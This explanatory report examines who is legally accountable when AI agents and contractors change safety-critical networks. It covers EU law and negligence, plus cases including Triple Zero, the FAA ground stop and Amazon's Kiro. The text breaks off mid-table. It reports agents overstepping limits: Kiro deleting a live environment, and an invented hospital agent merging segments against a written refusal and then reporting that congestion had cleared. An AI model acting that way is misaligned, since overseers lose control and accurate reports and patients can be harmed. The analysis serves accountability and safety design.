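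The railway rule makes each company the proposer of its own agent's change, so both would have to deal with the shared hazard. Whoever controls the equipment should run the lock and refuse access to any agent that doesn't use it. Here the two routes belong to different companies, so the call centre should require the lock in both contracts.

### A coordinator, advance notice or a fallback

A coordinator is most useful for faults that no company would find alone. In September 2025, a single Triple Zero call failed on another network in Wentworth Falls, west of Sydney, although the network was working. According to the Department of Infrastructure, the Custodian's questions led ACMA and the phone networks to a software fault in older Samsung phones. The networks had to block about 49,000 phones that could not be fixed. One failed call would have been easy to dismiss, so this case is good evidence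 that somebody should look at the whole system.

But a coordinator can act only on the information it receives. On the day of the Optus outage, the department was told that up to 10 calls were affected, and legal powers would not have corrected that figure. Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra's hands* (2026) reports that a Senate committee went further in September 2026, recommending that a public body take over answering emergency calls from Telstra. The committee also recommended reliability standards and an inquiry into ACMA's own role. 4BC's *Bureaucracy won't save lives* reports that Senator Sarah Henderson of the opposition Coalition replied that more bureaucracy would not fix the infrastructure. She has a point about the Optus outage at least, since Telstra's call-answering service worked normally that day.

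Australian companies already have to send the emergency services, the call-answering services and three government bodies real-time information about outages that affect emergency calls, but only after something has failed, according to ACMA's *Access emergency call service during network outages FAQs industry*. Requiring notice to dependent parties before every change would overwhelm them. A hospital with ten suppliers, each running an agent that makes 200 changes a day, would receive 2,000 notices a day. A duty limited to changes that could interrupt a service or remove a backup route would be manageable, but it would not have helped in September 2025, because the change had been classed as "no impact" and would not have triggered a notice.

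A fallback works even when the operator does not know who depends on its infrastructure. Suppose a hospital's main connection fails for 8.8 hours a year, and it buys a second one that is just as reliable. If the two fail independently, the hospital has no connection for about 32 seconds a year (8.8 hours × 0.001). If one in ten hours of failure has a cause that stops both, such as a shared cable duct or one agent that manages both, the hospital has no connection for about 53 minutes a year. The hospital should therefore ask both suppliers which cables, cloud services and agents they use, and unplug the main connection once a month to test the fallback.

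Safety-critical organisations should have a duty to keep such a fallback, because they know what they would lose. A small clinic may need public money for it. Someone calling an ambulance from a mobile phone can't arrange a fallback, so the networks have to provide it. The Point reports that the Senate committee wants all customers to be able to use another company's network when their own fails, but that Labor senators opposed the proposal and Coalition senators wanted to wait for a competition inquiry.

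Optus could have protected callers much more cheaply by testing a Triple Zero call as soon as the gateway went out of service. It first did so more than 13 hours later. As with the hospital's test alarm, a company whose agent can take such equipment out of service should have to place a test call from every affected region straight afterwards.

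## What the law assigns whatever the contract says

Companies can decide by contract which of them does a job and which repays another after an accident, but the contract cannot bind a patient who never signed it or stop a regulator from acting against the company named in law. In Australia, the regulator took Optus Mobile to court even though Nokia's engineers had done the work. In the EU, hospitals and the companies that run their networks already have security duties that a contract cannot remove, and from 9 December 2026 software makers will be liable if a defective program injures someone. By contrast, the main duties in the EU's AI Act will probably not apply to an agent that manages a hospital's own network.

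### What a contract can move

Suppose a court orders the agent provider in the invented hospital to pay an injured patient €1 million, and the provider's contract obliges the network company to repay 60% of such claims. The provider still owes the patient the full amount. It can then collect €600,000 from the network company, or only €100,000 if the contract caps the network company's liability at that amount. Neither clause affects the patient unless the provider goes bankrupt before paying.

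A hospital can pay the network company to install patches and report incidents. If the law gives the hospital those duties and the network company fails to report an incident, the regulator can fine the hospital, which then has to recover what it can under the contract.

Some laws also void particular contract clauses. In the UK, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence. A ward notice disclaiming responsibility for late alarms would therefore not protect the hospital from that liability.

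### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, places most of its duties on companies that supply or use "high-risk" systems. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. In the invented hospital example, the agent's supplier would be the provider and the network company would be the deployer, although the hospital might also count as a deployer if it directs the agent's work.

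A provider must build the system to meet the Act's requirements, including those on risk management and human oversight. *Article 16*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists further duties, such as keeping documentation and logs, putting the system through a conformity assessment before sale, and registering it.

The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the regulator. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and an engineer who has 36 seconds for each request arguably lacks that support.

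Breaching these duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. But the duties do not apply yet. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

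Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A telecoms company that installs an agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years, and it is unclear whether replacing the agent's model would end the exemption. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### When an agent counts as a safety component

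Annex III makes an agent high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit this to agents that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure and are used by an organisation that a member state has formally identified as critical. A system that controls fire alarms in a cloud company's data centre qualifies, but one that optimises a network does not. Adding a human approver does not change the classification.

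There are good reasons to doubt the narrow reading. *Recital 55*, in the Act's introduction, also covers systems that directly protect people's health and safety. The draft also dates from May, before the amending law changed the definition. Under the new articles, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation is not a safety component, but any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety" is one regardless. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the failure test captures systems that seem unrelated to safety.

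Suppose an agent takes emergency-call gateways out of service for maintenance at a telecoms company that its government has identified as critical. Under the draft guidelines, the agent would probably not be high-risk because it maintains a network. Under the July definition, it probably is a safety component because a mistake could leave callers without an ambulance. The July wording should prevail because it is law and the guidelines are only an interpretation. The provider would reply that Annex III covers systems *intended* as safety components, and that it never intended the agent to be one. According to the compliance software company Secure Privacy, the Commission has promised final guidelines by the end of 2026.

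The agent in the invented hospital would fall outside Annex III because the relevant list of digital infrastructure includes cloud services, data centres and public telecoms networks, but not a hospital's internal network. This would be true even if a government identified the hospital itself as critical under other EU rules. An agent can also be high-risk as a safety component of a medical device that needs an outside assessment, but this one works on the switches and is not part of the monitor. An agent that the monitor maker built into its own monitoring system might well qualify.

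The network company would have little more than a general duty to support its staff's understanding of AI. The hospital can still copy the Act's deployer duties into its contract with the network company. It would then have a claim if the company broke them, but no regulator would be involved.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

A deployer can take on the provider's much heavier duties without meaning to. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk afterwards, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A telecoms company that bought an agent for office networks and then gave it a safety role on its emergency-call equipment would probably meet the third condition.

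The companies can use a contract to avoid this result only in the first case, by agreeing that the original provider keeps its duties when another company puts its name on the product. The article contains no such exception for a modification or a new purpose, so the company that makes the change becomes the provider regardless of any contract.

The original provider must then help by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The invented hospital needs a similar duty to disclose from its agent provider. But a provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Most providers of office agents will presumably add that sentence to their terms, and a customer who ignores it will take on the provider's duties without getting its test results.

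The July amendments made it possible to fine companies for breaking these rules on cooperation. It is still uncertain how much a deployer can alter a system before the change counts as a substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was preparing guidelines on this.

### Security and device duties that already apply

The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity is more immediately relevant to the hospital than the AI Act. It covers healthcare providers of medium size and above and companies that manage other organisations' networks. The hospital and the network company must therefore each take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect their systems, including access control, backups and checks on suppliers. The details vary by country because national laws put the directive into effect.

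Under NIS2, an incident is any event, with or without an attacker, that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of a service that depends on a network. The late alarms would qualify. If an incident is significant, meaning that it causes or could cause severe disruption or considerable harm to other people, the organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The invented hospital would struggle to meet these deadlines if nobody noticed that the alarms were late.

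The maximum fine for "essential" organisations, which include large hospitals, must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That minimum is €16 million for a network company with a turnover of €800 million. It is €10 million for a hospital with an income of €300 million, because 2% of its income is €6 million.

The directive also requires an organisation's management body to approve and oversee its security measures, and it allows managers to be held liable. The medical director can accept the agent's residual risk under the hospital's agreement, but her acceptance does not relieve the board of its own duty.

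Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to give warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, or of a severe security incident, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). This duty could cover the switches and the agent's software. A tendency to drop priority rules during a merge would probably not trigger it, because no attacker is involved.

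The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires the monitor maker to state the minimum IT network characteristics and security measures its software needs to work as intended. The maker must therefore supply limits like GE Healthcare's on network delay, whereas the hospital network standard is voluntary. The maker must also reduce the risks of bad interactions between its software and the surrounding IT. But the regulation does not require the network company to read the instructions or configure its agent to respect them. The hospital has to require this by contract, though national rules on using medical devices may help in some countries.

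### Suing over defective software

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products without proof of carelessness, and it treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. A contract cannot limit or exclude the patient's claim. If several companies are liable for the same injury, the patient can recover the full amount from any of them.

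The directive also applies to companies that never signed a responsibility agreement. The agent provider counts as a manufacturer, and the model developer can be liable as the maker of a component if a defect in the model made the agent defective. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable too, so the network company should consider this liability before putting its logo on another company's agent.

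Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually defend itself by showing that the defect did not exist when it first sold the product. That defence no longer works if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the software is still under the manufacturer's control. If the agent provider replaced the model and the new one began merging medical segments, the provider could not rely on the agent having been safe when first sold. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian software developer's guide for small firms, considers the directive more important for them than the AI Act.

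Patients normally have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. This would be very hard with an AI agent, so the directive sometimes tells courts to presume part of it. A court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence the court has ordered it to produce, or breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the manufacturer then has to rebut the presumption.

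The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to private property. It also covers lost data, as Nicolas (2026) tells users of phone apps in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. It does not cover data used for professional purposes, such as the hospital's records, or money the hospital loses by cancelling operations. In countries that allow this defence, a manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

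National parliaments have to pass laws to put the directive into effect, and some are late. Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky. Until parliament passes one, a patient there cannot normally rely on the directive against a private company. An agent that was on the market before the deadline generally stays under the old law, under which the status of software was disputed. A substantial modification can bring the agent under the new law.

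### England, the United States and Singapore

England has two binding standards that resemble the hospital network standard. DCB0129 applies to companies that make health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the health organisations that use them. Both the company and the health organisation must keep a log of hazards to patients, write a safety case and appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer. The company analyses its product and passes on its findings, and the hospital adds the hazards of its own wards. If the invented hospital were in England, it could not leave the clinical judgement about late alarms to network engineers.

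Pairing DCB0129 with DCB0160 works well for an electronic prescribing system. But an agent that configures network switches is probably not a health IT system, because it handles network settings, not information for a patient's care. Its provider may therefore have no duties under DCB0129. The hospital should still update its DCB0160 safety case for the monitoring system when a network change affects that system, so it needs to know about such changes.

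English courts can also hold a hospital liable for a contractor's negligence. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court decided that some organisations with vulnerable people in their care have a duty they cannot delegate, and gave hospital patients as an example. A patient who sued over the merge could argue that safe monitoring is part of the care the hospital took on. The hospital would answer that running the switches is background IT work.

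In the US, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets security duties for makers of medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Since 29 March 2023, a company seeking clearance for such a device has had to submit a plan for finding and fixing flaws, show that it will supply patches, and list the device's software components. The section does not bind the hospital, the network company or the agent provider, and it does not cover older devices that need no new clearance. An agent that installed the maker's patches faster would help security, but the section does not determine who is responsible if the agent disrupts the network while doing so.

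Most of the invented case would therefore depend on contracts and on state negligence law. Judge Learned Hand gave a famous test for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which found fault with the owner of a barge that broke loose while nobody was on board. A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the loss L:

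B < P × L

Suppose a device that sends test alarms costs $10,000 a year and has a 1 in 200 chance each year of preventing a death, which a court values at $5 million. Then P × L is $25,000, more than the device costs, and a hospital or network company that refused to buy it would look negligent. Courts rarely have figures this exact, but the test shows why cheap checks matter so much legally, and removing the agent's permission to merge segments would have cost almost nothing.

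California is now testing in court how much care model developers owe. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026, alleging that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The case follows alleged cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, including the one on Hugging Face. A ruling against OpenAI would make it harder for a developer to argue that only its customers are responsible for what agents do, but it would not automatically help a patient whose alarm was late.

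Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, is voluntary, but it states that organisations remain accountable for what their agents do. It advises them to limit an agent's access in advance, set points at which a person must approve its actions, and divide responsibilities clearly in contracts with suppliers. A Singaporean court could use this advice as evidence of what a careful company does.

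### The merge, party by party

Suppose the hypothetical hospital is large and is in an EU country that has put NIS2 and the new liability directive into national law. The provider supplies the agent in January 2027, and a patient dies after a late alarm.

| Party | Possible fine | Possible claim by the patient's family |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Under NIS2, for inadequate measures or a missing report | Negligence or breach of its duty of care, for not checking what the agent could do |
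| Network company | Under NIS2, as a company that manages networks | Negligence; product liability only if it branded or substantially modified the agent |
| Agent provider | Probably none under the AI Act for the merge itself | Product liability, if the agent was defective |
| Model developer | Only under the AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models | Product liability, if the model was a defective component |
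| Monitor maker | Under medical device law, if it left out the network requirements | Product liability, if a safe monitor would have warned that alarms were late |

The network company is in the weakest position because it gave the agent permission to merge segments. It might argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. Blycha and colleagues reject this defence because negligence depends on whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it would happen. Everyone knows by now that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, so a careful company guards against their unpredictability. This argument is convincing when anyone could have seen from the agent's permissions that it could merge segments.

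The provider has a better defence because its agent worked as advertised. A court would ask what safety people are entitled to expect in any reasonably foreseeable use. If the provider sold the agent to a company it knew served hospitals, an agent that deletes a priority rule without a warning is probably defective. If the provider clearly excluded use on medical networks, the family's claim is much weaker.

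### Harms that no rule clearly covers

A late alarm does not always change the outcome. Suppose a patient whose heart stops has a 40% chance of surviving with prompt treatment and a 10% chance after the delay. Of 100 such patients, 90 die after the delay, but 60 would have died anyway, so the delay caused 30 of the 90 deaths, or a third. A court that requires proof that the delay more likely than not caused the death would reject a claim over any of the 90. The House of Lords refused to compensate a patient for a reduced chance of recovery in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), while French courts can award a share of the damages for a lost chance. The directive's presumptions may help claimants, but only against a manufacturer, and the manufacturer can use the same survival figures to rebut them.

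Two agents can also cause harm together without either being clearly defective. When the telecoms and cloud companies' agents cut off the emergency call centre, a caller who could not get through might have to prove that one of the companies was negligent because it had not agreed on a lock with the other.

Near misses mostly go uncompensated, and rightly so. If alarms were late for six hours and no patient needed help, nobody has an injury to claim for. But the law should still ensure that somebody finds out about the delay, and the NIS2 duty to report applies only to significant incidents.

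The contract almost entirely determines how much of its own losses the hospital can recover. If it had to move 40 patients and cancel a week of surgery, it could recover only up to the cap it had agreed with the network company. A hospital should therefore negotiate that cap with the cost of closing a ward in mind, not the monthly fee for running the network.

### Strict liability, negligence and compulsory insurance

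European politicians disagree about whether AI needs further liability rules. The Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for new legislation in a parliamentary debate in October 2026. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everybody would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

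Kokalari's reply doesn't help an injured patient, because fines under the AI Act go to the state and the Act's high-risk duties would probably not cover the hospital's agent. But van Sparrentak's comparison fits the new Product Liability Directive, which already treats software much like a charger. The remaining gap is the liability of the deployer, which decided where to use the agent but did not make it. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove, but would not have made anyone liable without it.

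The case for strict liability, under which the deployer pays whether or not it was careless, rests partly on the number of changes an agent makes. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell argued that negligence rules encourage companies to be careful but not to do less of a dangerous activity. The earlier estimates were 7.3 disruptions a year at 200 changes a day and 1.46 at 40 changes a day. If 1 disruption in 100 causes an injury costing €1 million, the expected cost is €73,000 a year at the higher rate and €14,600 at the lower one. A strictly liable network company would make fewer changes unless the extra ones were worth more than the €58,400 a year it would save. Under negligence, a company with reasonable checks pays nothing at either rate, so the patients bear the cost of injuries from the extra changes.

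Strict liability also means the family doesn't have to prove what a careful network engineer would have done. The main argument against it is that agents also prevent disruptions, and a company that must pay for every harm its agent causes, but only for careless mistakes by its engineers, may keep using engineers even where the agent is safer. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying strict liability to every change on a network that carries alarms, whether a person or an agent makes it.

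Negligence law is flexible and already in place. A company that removes a dangerous permission is less likely to be held liable, and one that did everything it reasonably could is not liable. But negligence works badly when the standard of care is unknown, and few courts have yet considered what a careful deployer of a network agent should do. The first families to sue would have to pay the legal costs of establishing that standard.

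Neither rule helps if the company has no money. EU law already requires makers of medical devices to have financial cover for their potential liability in proportion to the risk of the device and the size of the company. A similar requirement for agents on safety-critical networks would protect patients if a young provider went bankrupt, and insurers would probably demand tests and logs before offering cover. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could deter companies from using agents if they cannot insure against it. They also propose a registry that would tie each agent to a legally responsible person. This gives them an interest in showing that current arrangements are inadequate, but an insurer does need to know whose agent it is covering.

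Insurance is harder to provide when many customers use the same model. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance a year of a €1 million claim. If the claims are independent, an insurer can expect about ten a year, or €10 million, and will rarely see more than 20. If instead the claims would all come from one faulty model update, with a 1% chance of happening each year, the average is still €10 million a year, but about one year in 100 would bring €1 billion in claims and the rest would bring none. Few insurers could pay that, so a compulsory scheme would need either a government guarantee for the largest losses or a rule that providers update a few customers at a time.

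When a network carries alarms, the fairest way to protect patients seems to be to make the company that controls the changes strictly liable and require it by law to insure against that liability. That company can still recover money from a provider that hid a fault. Until lawmakers adopt such a rule, a hospital can get much of the benefit by letting an agent onto its switches only if the network company carries insurance that pays injured patients without proof of fault.

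## Working out who answers after a failure

Insurance can compensate a patient without proof of fault, but someone still has to find out what went wrong, or the same change may hurt the next patient. Investigators need to rebuild the sequence of changes from records and compare what each party did with what it had agreed to do. The US ground stop of November 2026 shows how hard this is when a company under investigation holds the records. No AI agent took part, so the case tests only how well the people and companies had divided their duties.

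### The order of work

After a harmful change, the work has five steps:

1. Restore the service. If an agent made the change, stop it first, or it may keep altering the network while engineers repair it.
2. Preserve the records, including the configuration that failed.
3. Rebuild the chain of changes, back to the decisions that made the failure possible.
4. Compare each party's conduct with its agreed duty.
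5. Settle who pays and who has to correct what.

Restoring the service can destroy evidence. A switch that restarts loses the contents of its working memory, and an engineer who reloads last week's configuration may overwrite the one that failed. Copying the failed configuration usually takes seconds, so engineers should do that first. If copying would take 20 minutes and alarms are arriving late, they should fix the alarms and accept losing the evidence. Disconnecting a faulty device is often better than repairing it immediately, because that ends the harm and leaves the device unchanged.

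An earlier change may be at fault even when the latest one triggered the failure. Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 happened because a change exposed an old bug that had been dormant since an earlier change introduced it. An investigator who stopped at the later change would have blamed the people who made it, although it would have done no harm without the bug.

### The ground stop of 13 November

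L3Harris, a US defence and technology contractor, owns and runs the telecoms network that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses for air traffic control. The network carries radar data and controllers' conversations with pilots. L3Harris is doing routine work to replace the network's copper lines with fibre and its 20-year-old Cisco routers with devices from Juniper, which belongs to HPE. The contract is worth $1.7 billion and could reach $3.5 billion (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said that 3,700 lines had moved to fibre and 1,500 remained.

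On 21 October, technicians tried and failed to install a Juniper device at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. An L3Harris technician tried again on 13 November. Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports Bedford's testimony that a flaw in the fibre line made the device hard to configure. The technician did not know about the flaw and "ultimately forced it through". This set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, and the flood spread across the network.

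The FAA counted about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. According to *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation* (Burke, 2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the new routers kept working but Cisco equipment from 2001 could not keep up.

The trouble began at about 3.30 pm Eastern time (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). It affected 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude. Radar and radio signals cut in and out, sometimes on both the main and backup lines. Duffy announced a nationwide ground stop, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely (Scribner, *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*, 2026). The network stabilised after L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. Flights resumed at 8.15 pm, ending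 the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026) reports more than 18,000 over three days.

### Four explanations

L3Harris blamed an "incompatibility between two different types of network routers" in its statement of 30 November. It said that moving a circuit from copper to fibre had made the problem worse, and that it had asked the router manufacturer, which it did not name, for a software change.

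HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, had already denied that his company's product failed. In Burke (2026), *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked ‘As Configured’*, he says that the device is a bridge between old circuits and modern networks rather than a router. He says it operated as configured, but that multicasting, which sends the same message to many recipients at once, was switched on even though this job did not need it. Neri also pointed out that the operator owns the network and installs, manages and monitors the devices on it. HPE later added that it does not make the router for which L3Harris wants new software. Cisco has declined to comment.

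Duffy called the failure "our vendor's error" at a Senate hearing on 2 December, according to Associated Press' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026). He said L3Harris had misconfigured the device and was poorly equipped to monitor the network. When Senator Tammy Duckworth pressed him on his department's duty to supervise contractors, he conceded that its oversight was "not to the level we should have", as ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports.

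Bedford gave a broader explanation to a House committee the day before, blaming a bad installation, a bad configuration, and a "design flaw" that the FAA and L3Harris had both missed until three elements combined. In November, he had gone further than anyone else, saying, "I am the chief accountability officer" and "I take full responsibility for it."

These explanations conflict less than they seem to. A device can work as configured and still be configured wrongly. Two devices may clash only because one has an unnecessary feature switched on, and a technician can force through an installation that would not have caused a failure in a better-designed system. L3Harris, HPE and Duffy each stressed a cause that somebody else controlled.

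| Explanation | Duty it points to | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| L3Harris: incompatible routers | Testing old and new equipment together before installation | Laboratory results for the two types |
| HPE: an unnecessary feature | Configuring the device for its job | The configuration file, and who switched the feature on |
| Duffy: contractor error and weak monitoring | Installing carefully and watching the network | Notes from both installation attempts, and any alerts that afternoon |
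| Bedford: bad installation and a design flaw | Reviewing the design and supervising the work | Design reviews and the FAA's approvals |

The bad installation in Arkansas probably isn't the whole explanation, because a device installed in Texas a few weeks earlier also caused problems. A setting both devices shared could explain both problems. But the government says 68 similar devices had caused no problems, so the setting alone probably doesn't explain them either. Bedford's explanation, that several faults combined, fits these facts best.

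On this evidence, L3Harris should answer for the installation and the monitoring, since it owned the network and did the work. The failed attempt in October was a good reason to check the fibre line before trying again. The FAA should answer for weak supervision and for relying on a network in which one remote site could disrupt 17 centres. It had some warning from a 2009 outage that delayed 820 flights. The Transportation Department's inspector general traced that outage to a router that a technician from Harris, one of L3Harris's predecessors, had misconfigured. HPE's share depends on whether the multicasting feature was on by default and whether HPE warned installers about it, neither of which Neri addressed.

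Bedford took responsibility as head of the agency that oversees air traffic, which is close to what a risk owner does. His statement doesn't mean that he caused the failure, settle who should pay for it, or change L3Harris's duties. A leader's acceptance of responsibility is useful because the public knows whom to question, but if investigators stopped there, the next device would be just as badly configured.

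### Who holds the records

Duffy told the Senate that L3Harris had refused to hand over its logs from the outage. "I can't get the logs because they own it," he said, according to Reuters' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026). L3Harris replied that it had given the FAA full access to all the logs, and that the FAA had been reviewing them at the company's headquarters since 14 November.

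Both statements could be true, because reading logs in a company's office is different from having a copy. A visitor can't easily check whether anything is missing, or return to the data a month later with a new question. The technician was the most important witness, but Bedford told reporters that the FAA had been unable to interview them, as The Straits Times reports. Much of the testing took place at L3Harris's laboratory in Florida, though with the FBI on site.

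Later that day, Duffy asked the inspector general to investigate L3Harris and to review the FAA's oversight of it. His memo lists possible problems with testing and disclosure before deployment, the installation, monitoring, and the response to the incident. This is a sensible way to organise an investigation, because investigators can check whether L3Harris met its duty under each heading. L3Harris welcomed the inquiry and promised to cooperate. The inspector general is independent of the company but belongs to the department whose supervision is also in question, so the FAA review will need particular care.

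A risk owner who has to ask a contractor for the logs after a failure probably knew too little about the risk beforehand. In the invented hospital, the contract should give the hospital its own copy of every record as soon as the agent creates it. At 200 changes a day and 20 kilobytes a record, the copies would take up about 1.5 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

### Amazon's Kiro

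The December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business involved an agent, the company's Kiro coding tool. The Financial Times reported that Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, which interrupted a service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access, saying that the engineer who used Kiro had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Customers use the affected service to track their cloud spending, so the stakes were far lower than in a hospital.

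Both explanations can be true, because an agent does this kind of damage only if it attempts a harmful action and its permissions allow that action:

P(damage) = P(attempt) × P(allowed, given an attempt)

Suppose an agent tries to delete a live environment once in 1,000 tasks, and the access controls let through one attempt in ten. The agent will then do damage once in 10,000 tasks. Making the attempts ten times rarer would reduce the damage exactly as much as making the controls ten times stricter, so it makes no sense to ask whether the attempt or the failure to block it was the real cause.

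The two explanations point to different duties. If the agent chose badly, the agent provider should have tested how it behaves when deletion is an option and told customers the results. If the access was too broad, the deployer should have restricted it. Amazon was both provider and deployer, so it is responsible for the incident either way. But Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation about access, which its customers control. If the invented network company had been running Kiro, the choice of explanation could have determined which company had to pay.

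Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but the provider's share of responsibility depends on how likely the agent was to do so. Investigators can estimate this by giving the same version of the agent the same task 100 times on an isolated copy of the system. If it deletes the environment in 30 runs, the provider should have discovered the problem before selling the product. If it never does, the deletion was probably rare, although by the rule of thumb used earlier its true rate could still be as high as 3%.

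Asking the agent why it acted is much less useful. The agent composes its answer afterwards, and that answer may have little to do with what led to the action.

### What an agent has to record

Such a replay is possible only if the investigators know which version of the agent acted and what it was told to do. An agent should leave at least six records for every change. For the merge in the invented hospital, they might look like this:

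| Record | Entry for the merge | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The network company's agent number 3 | Whether a person or an agent made the change, and whose agent it was |
| Model version | The version installed nine days earlier | Whether the agent had changed since its last tests |
| Instruction | "Relieve congestion on the ward router" | Whether a person asked for a merge or the agent chose it |
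| Permission used | Change segments on any switch | Who granted the access, and whether the risk owner had accepted it |
| Systems touched | Twelve switches, with their settings before and after | What else the change could have affected, and how to undo it |
| Approver | None | Whether anyone agreed to the change, and what that person saw |

If somebody approved the change, the record should include the exact request and how long it was on the screen, because an approver can answer only for what they had a fair chance to check.

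The times have to be accurate too, so every device should take its time from the same source. At 200 changes a day, the agent makes a change every seven minutes on average. If the ward's clock is ten minutes ahead of the switches' clocks, an investigator could easily match a late alarm to the wrong change.

The network company shouldn't be able to edit the records unnoticed. A common method is to give each record a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the record and the previous fingerprint:

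fingerprint(n) = H(record(n), fingerprint(n − 1))

H is a hash function, which gives a completely different code if even one character of its input changes. If someone alters record 57, its fingerprint and all the later ones will no longer match the hospital's copies. Comparing fingerprints can't reveal a change that the agent never recorded, so the switches should keep their own list of changes, and the hospital should check every night that each listed change has a matching record from an agent or an engineer.

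### The finding on the late alarms

Suppose the invented hospital had signed the eight-duty agreement before the agent started work. The medical director had accepted the risk of changes to office equipment but refused, in writing, to allow any merge involving monitors. The agent merged the segments anyway, and a patient suffered a brain injury after an alarm arrived three minutes late.

The hospital and its suppliers appoint an investigator who works for none of them. From the records, she puts together this sequence:

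| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ten weeks before | The medical director refuses merges. The network company adds this limit to the agent's instructions but leaves its permission to merge segments in place. |
| Nine days before | The agent provider installs a new model, after giving two weeks' notice. The network company does not repeat its tests. |
| 2.10 pm | The agent merges the segments and deletes the priority rule for alarms. |
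| 2.14 pm | The agent checks its own work and reports that the congestion has cleared. |
| 2.30 pm | A test alarm takes 900 milliseconds, against a limit of 250. The alert goes only to the network company, where an engineer marks it as low priority because every monitor is still connected. |
| 4.40 pm | The patient's alarm reaches the nurses three minutes late. |
| 5.05 pm | The ward rings the hospital's risk manager, who stops the agent. |
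| 5.20 pm | Engineers copy the failed configuration and restore the old one. Test alarms arrive on time again. |

The investigator then replays the task on a copy of the network. The old model merges the segments in none of 100 runs, and the new one merges them in 31. She also learns that two of the provider's other customers had reported losing priority rules after a merge, and that the provider had told nobody.

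Three parties failed in a duty. For each failure, the investigator asks whether the patient would have been safe without it.

| Party | What it should have done | Would this have protected the patient? |
|---|---|---|
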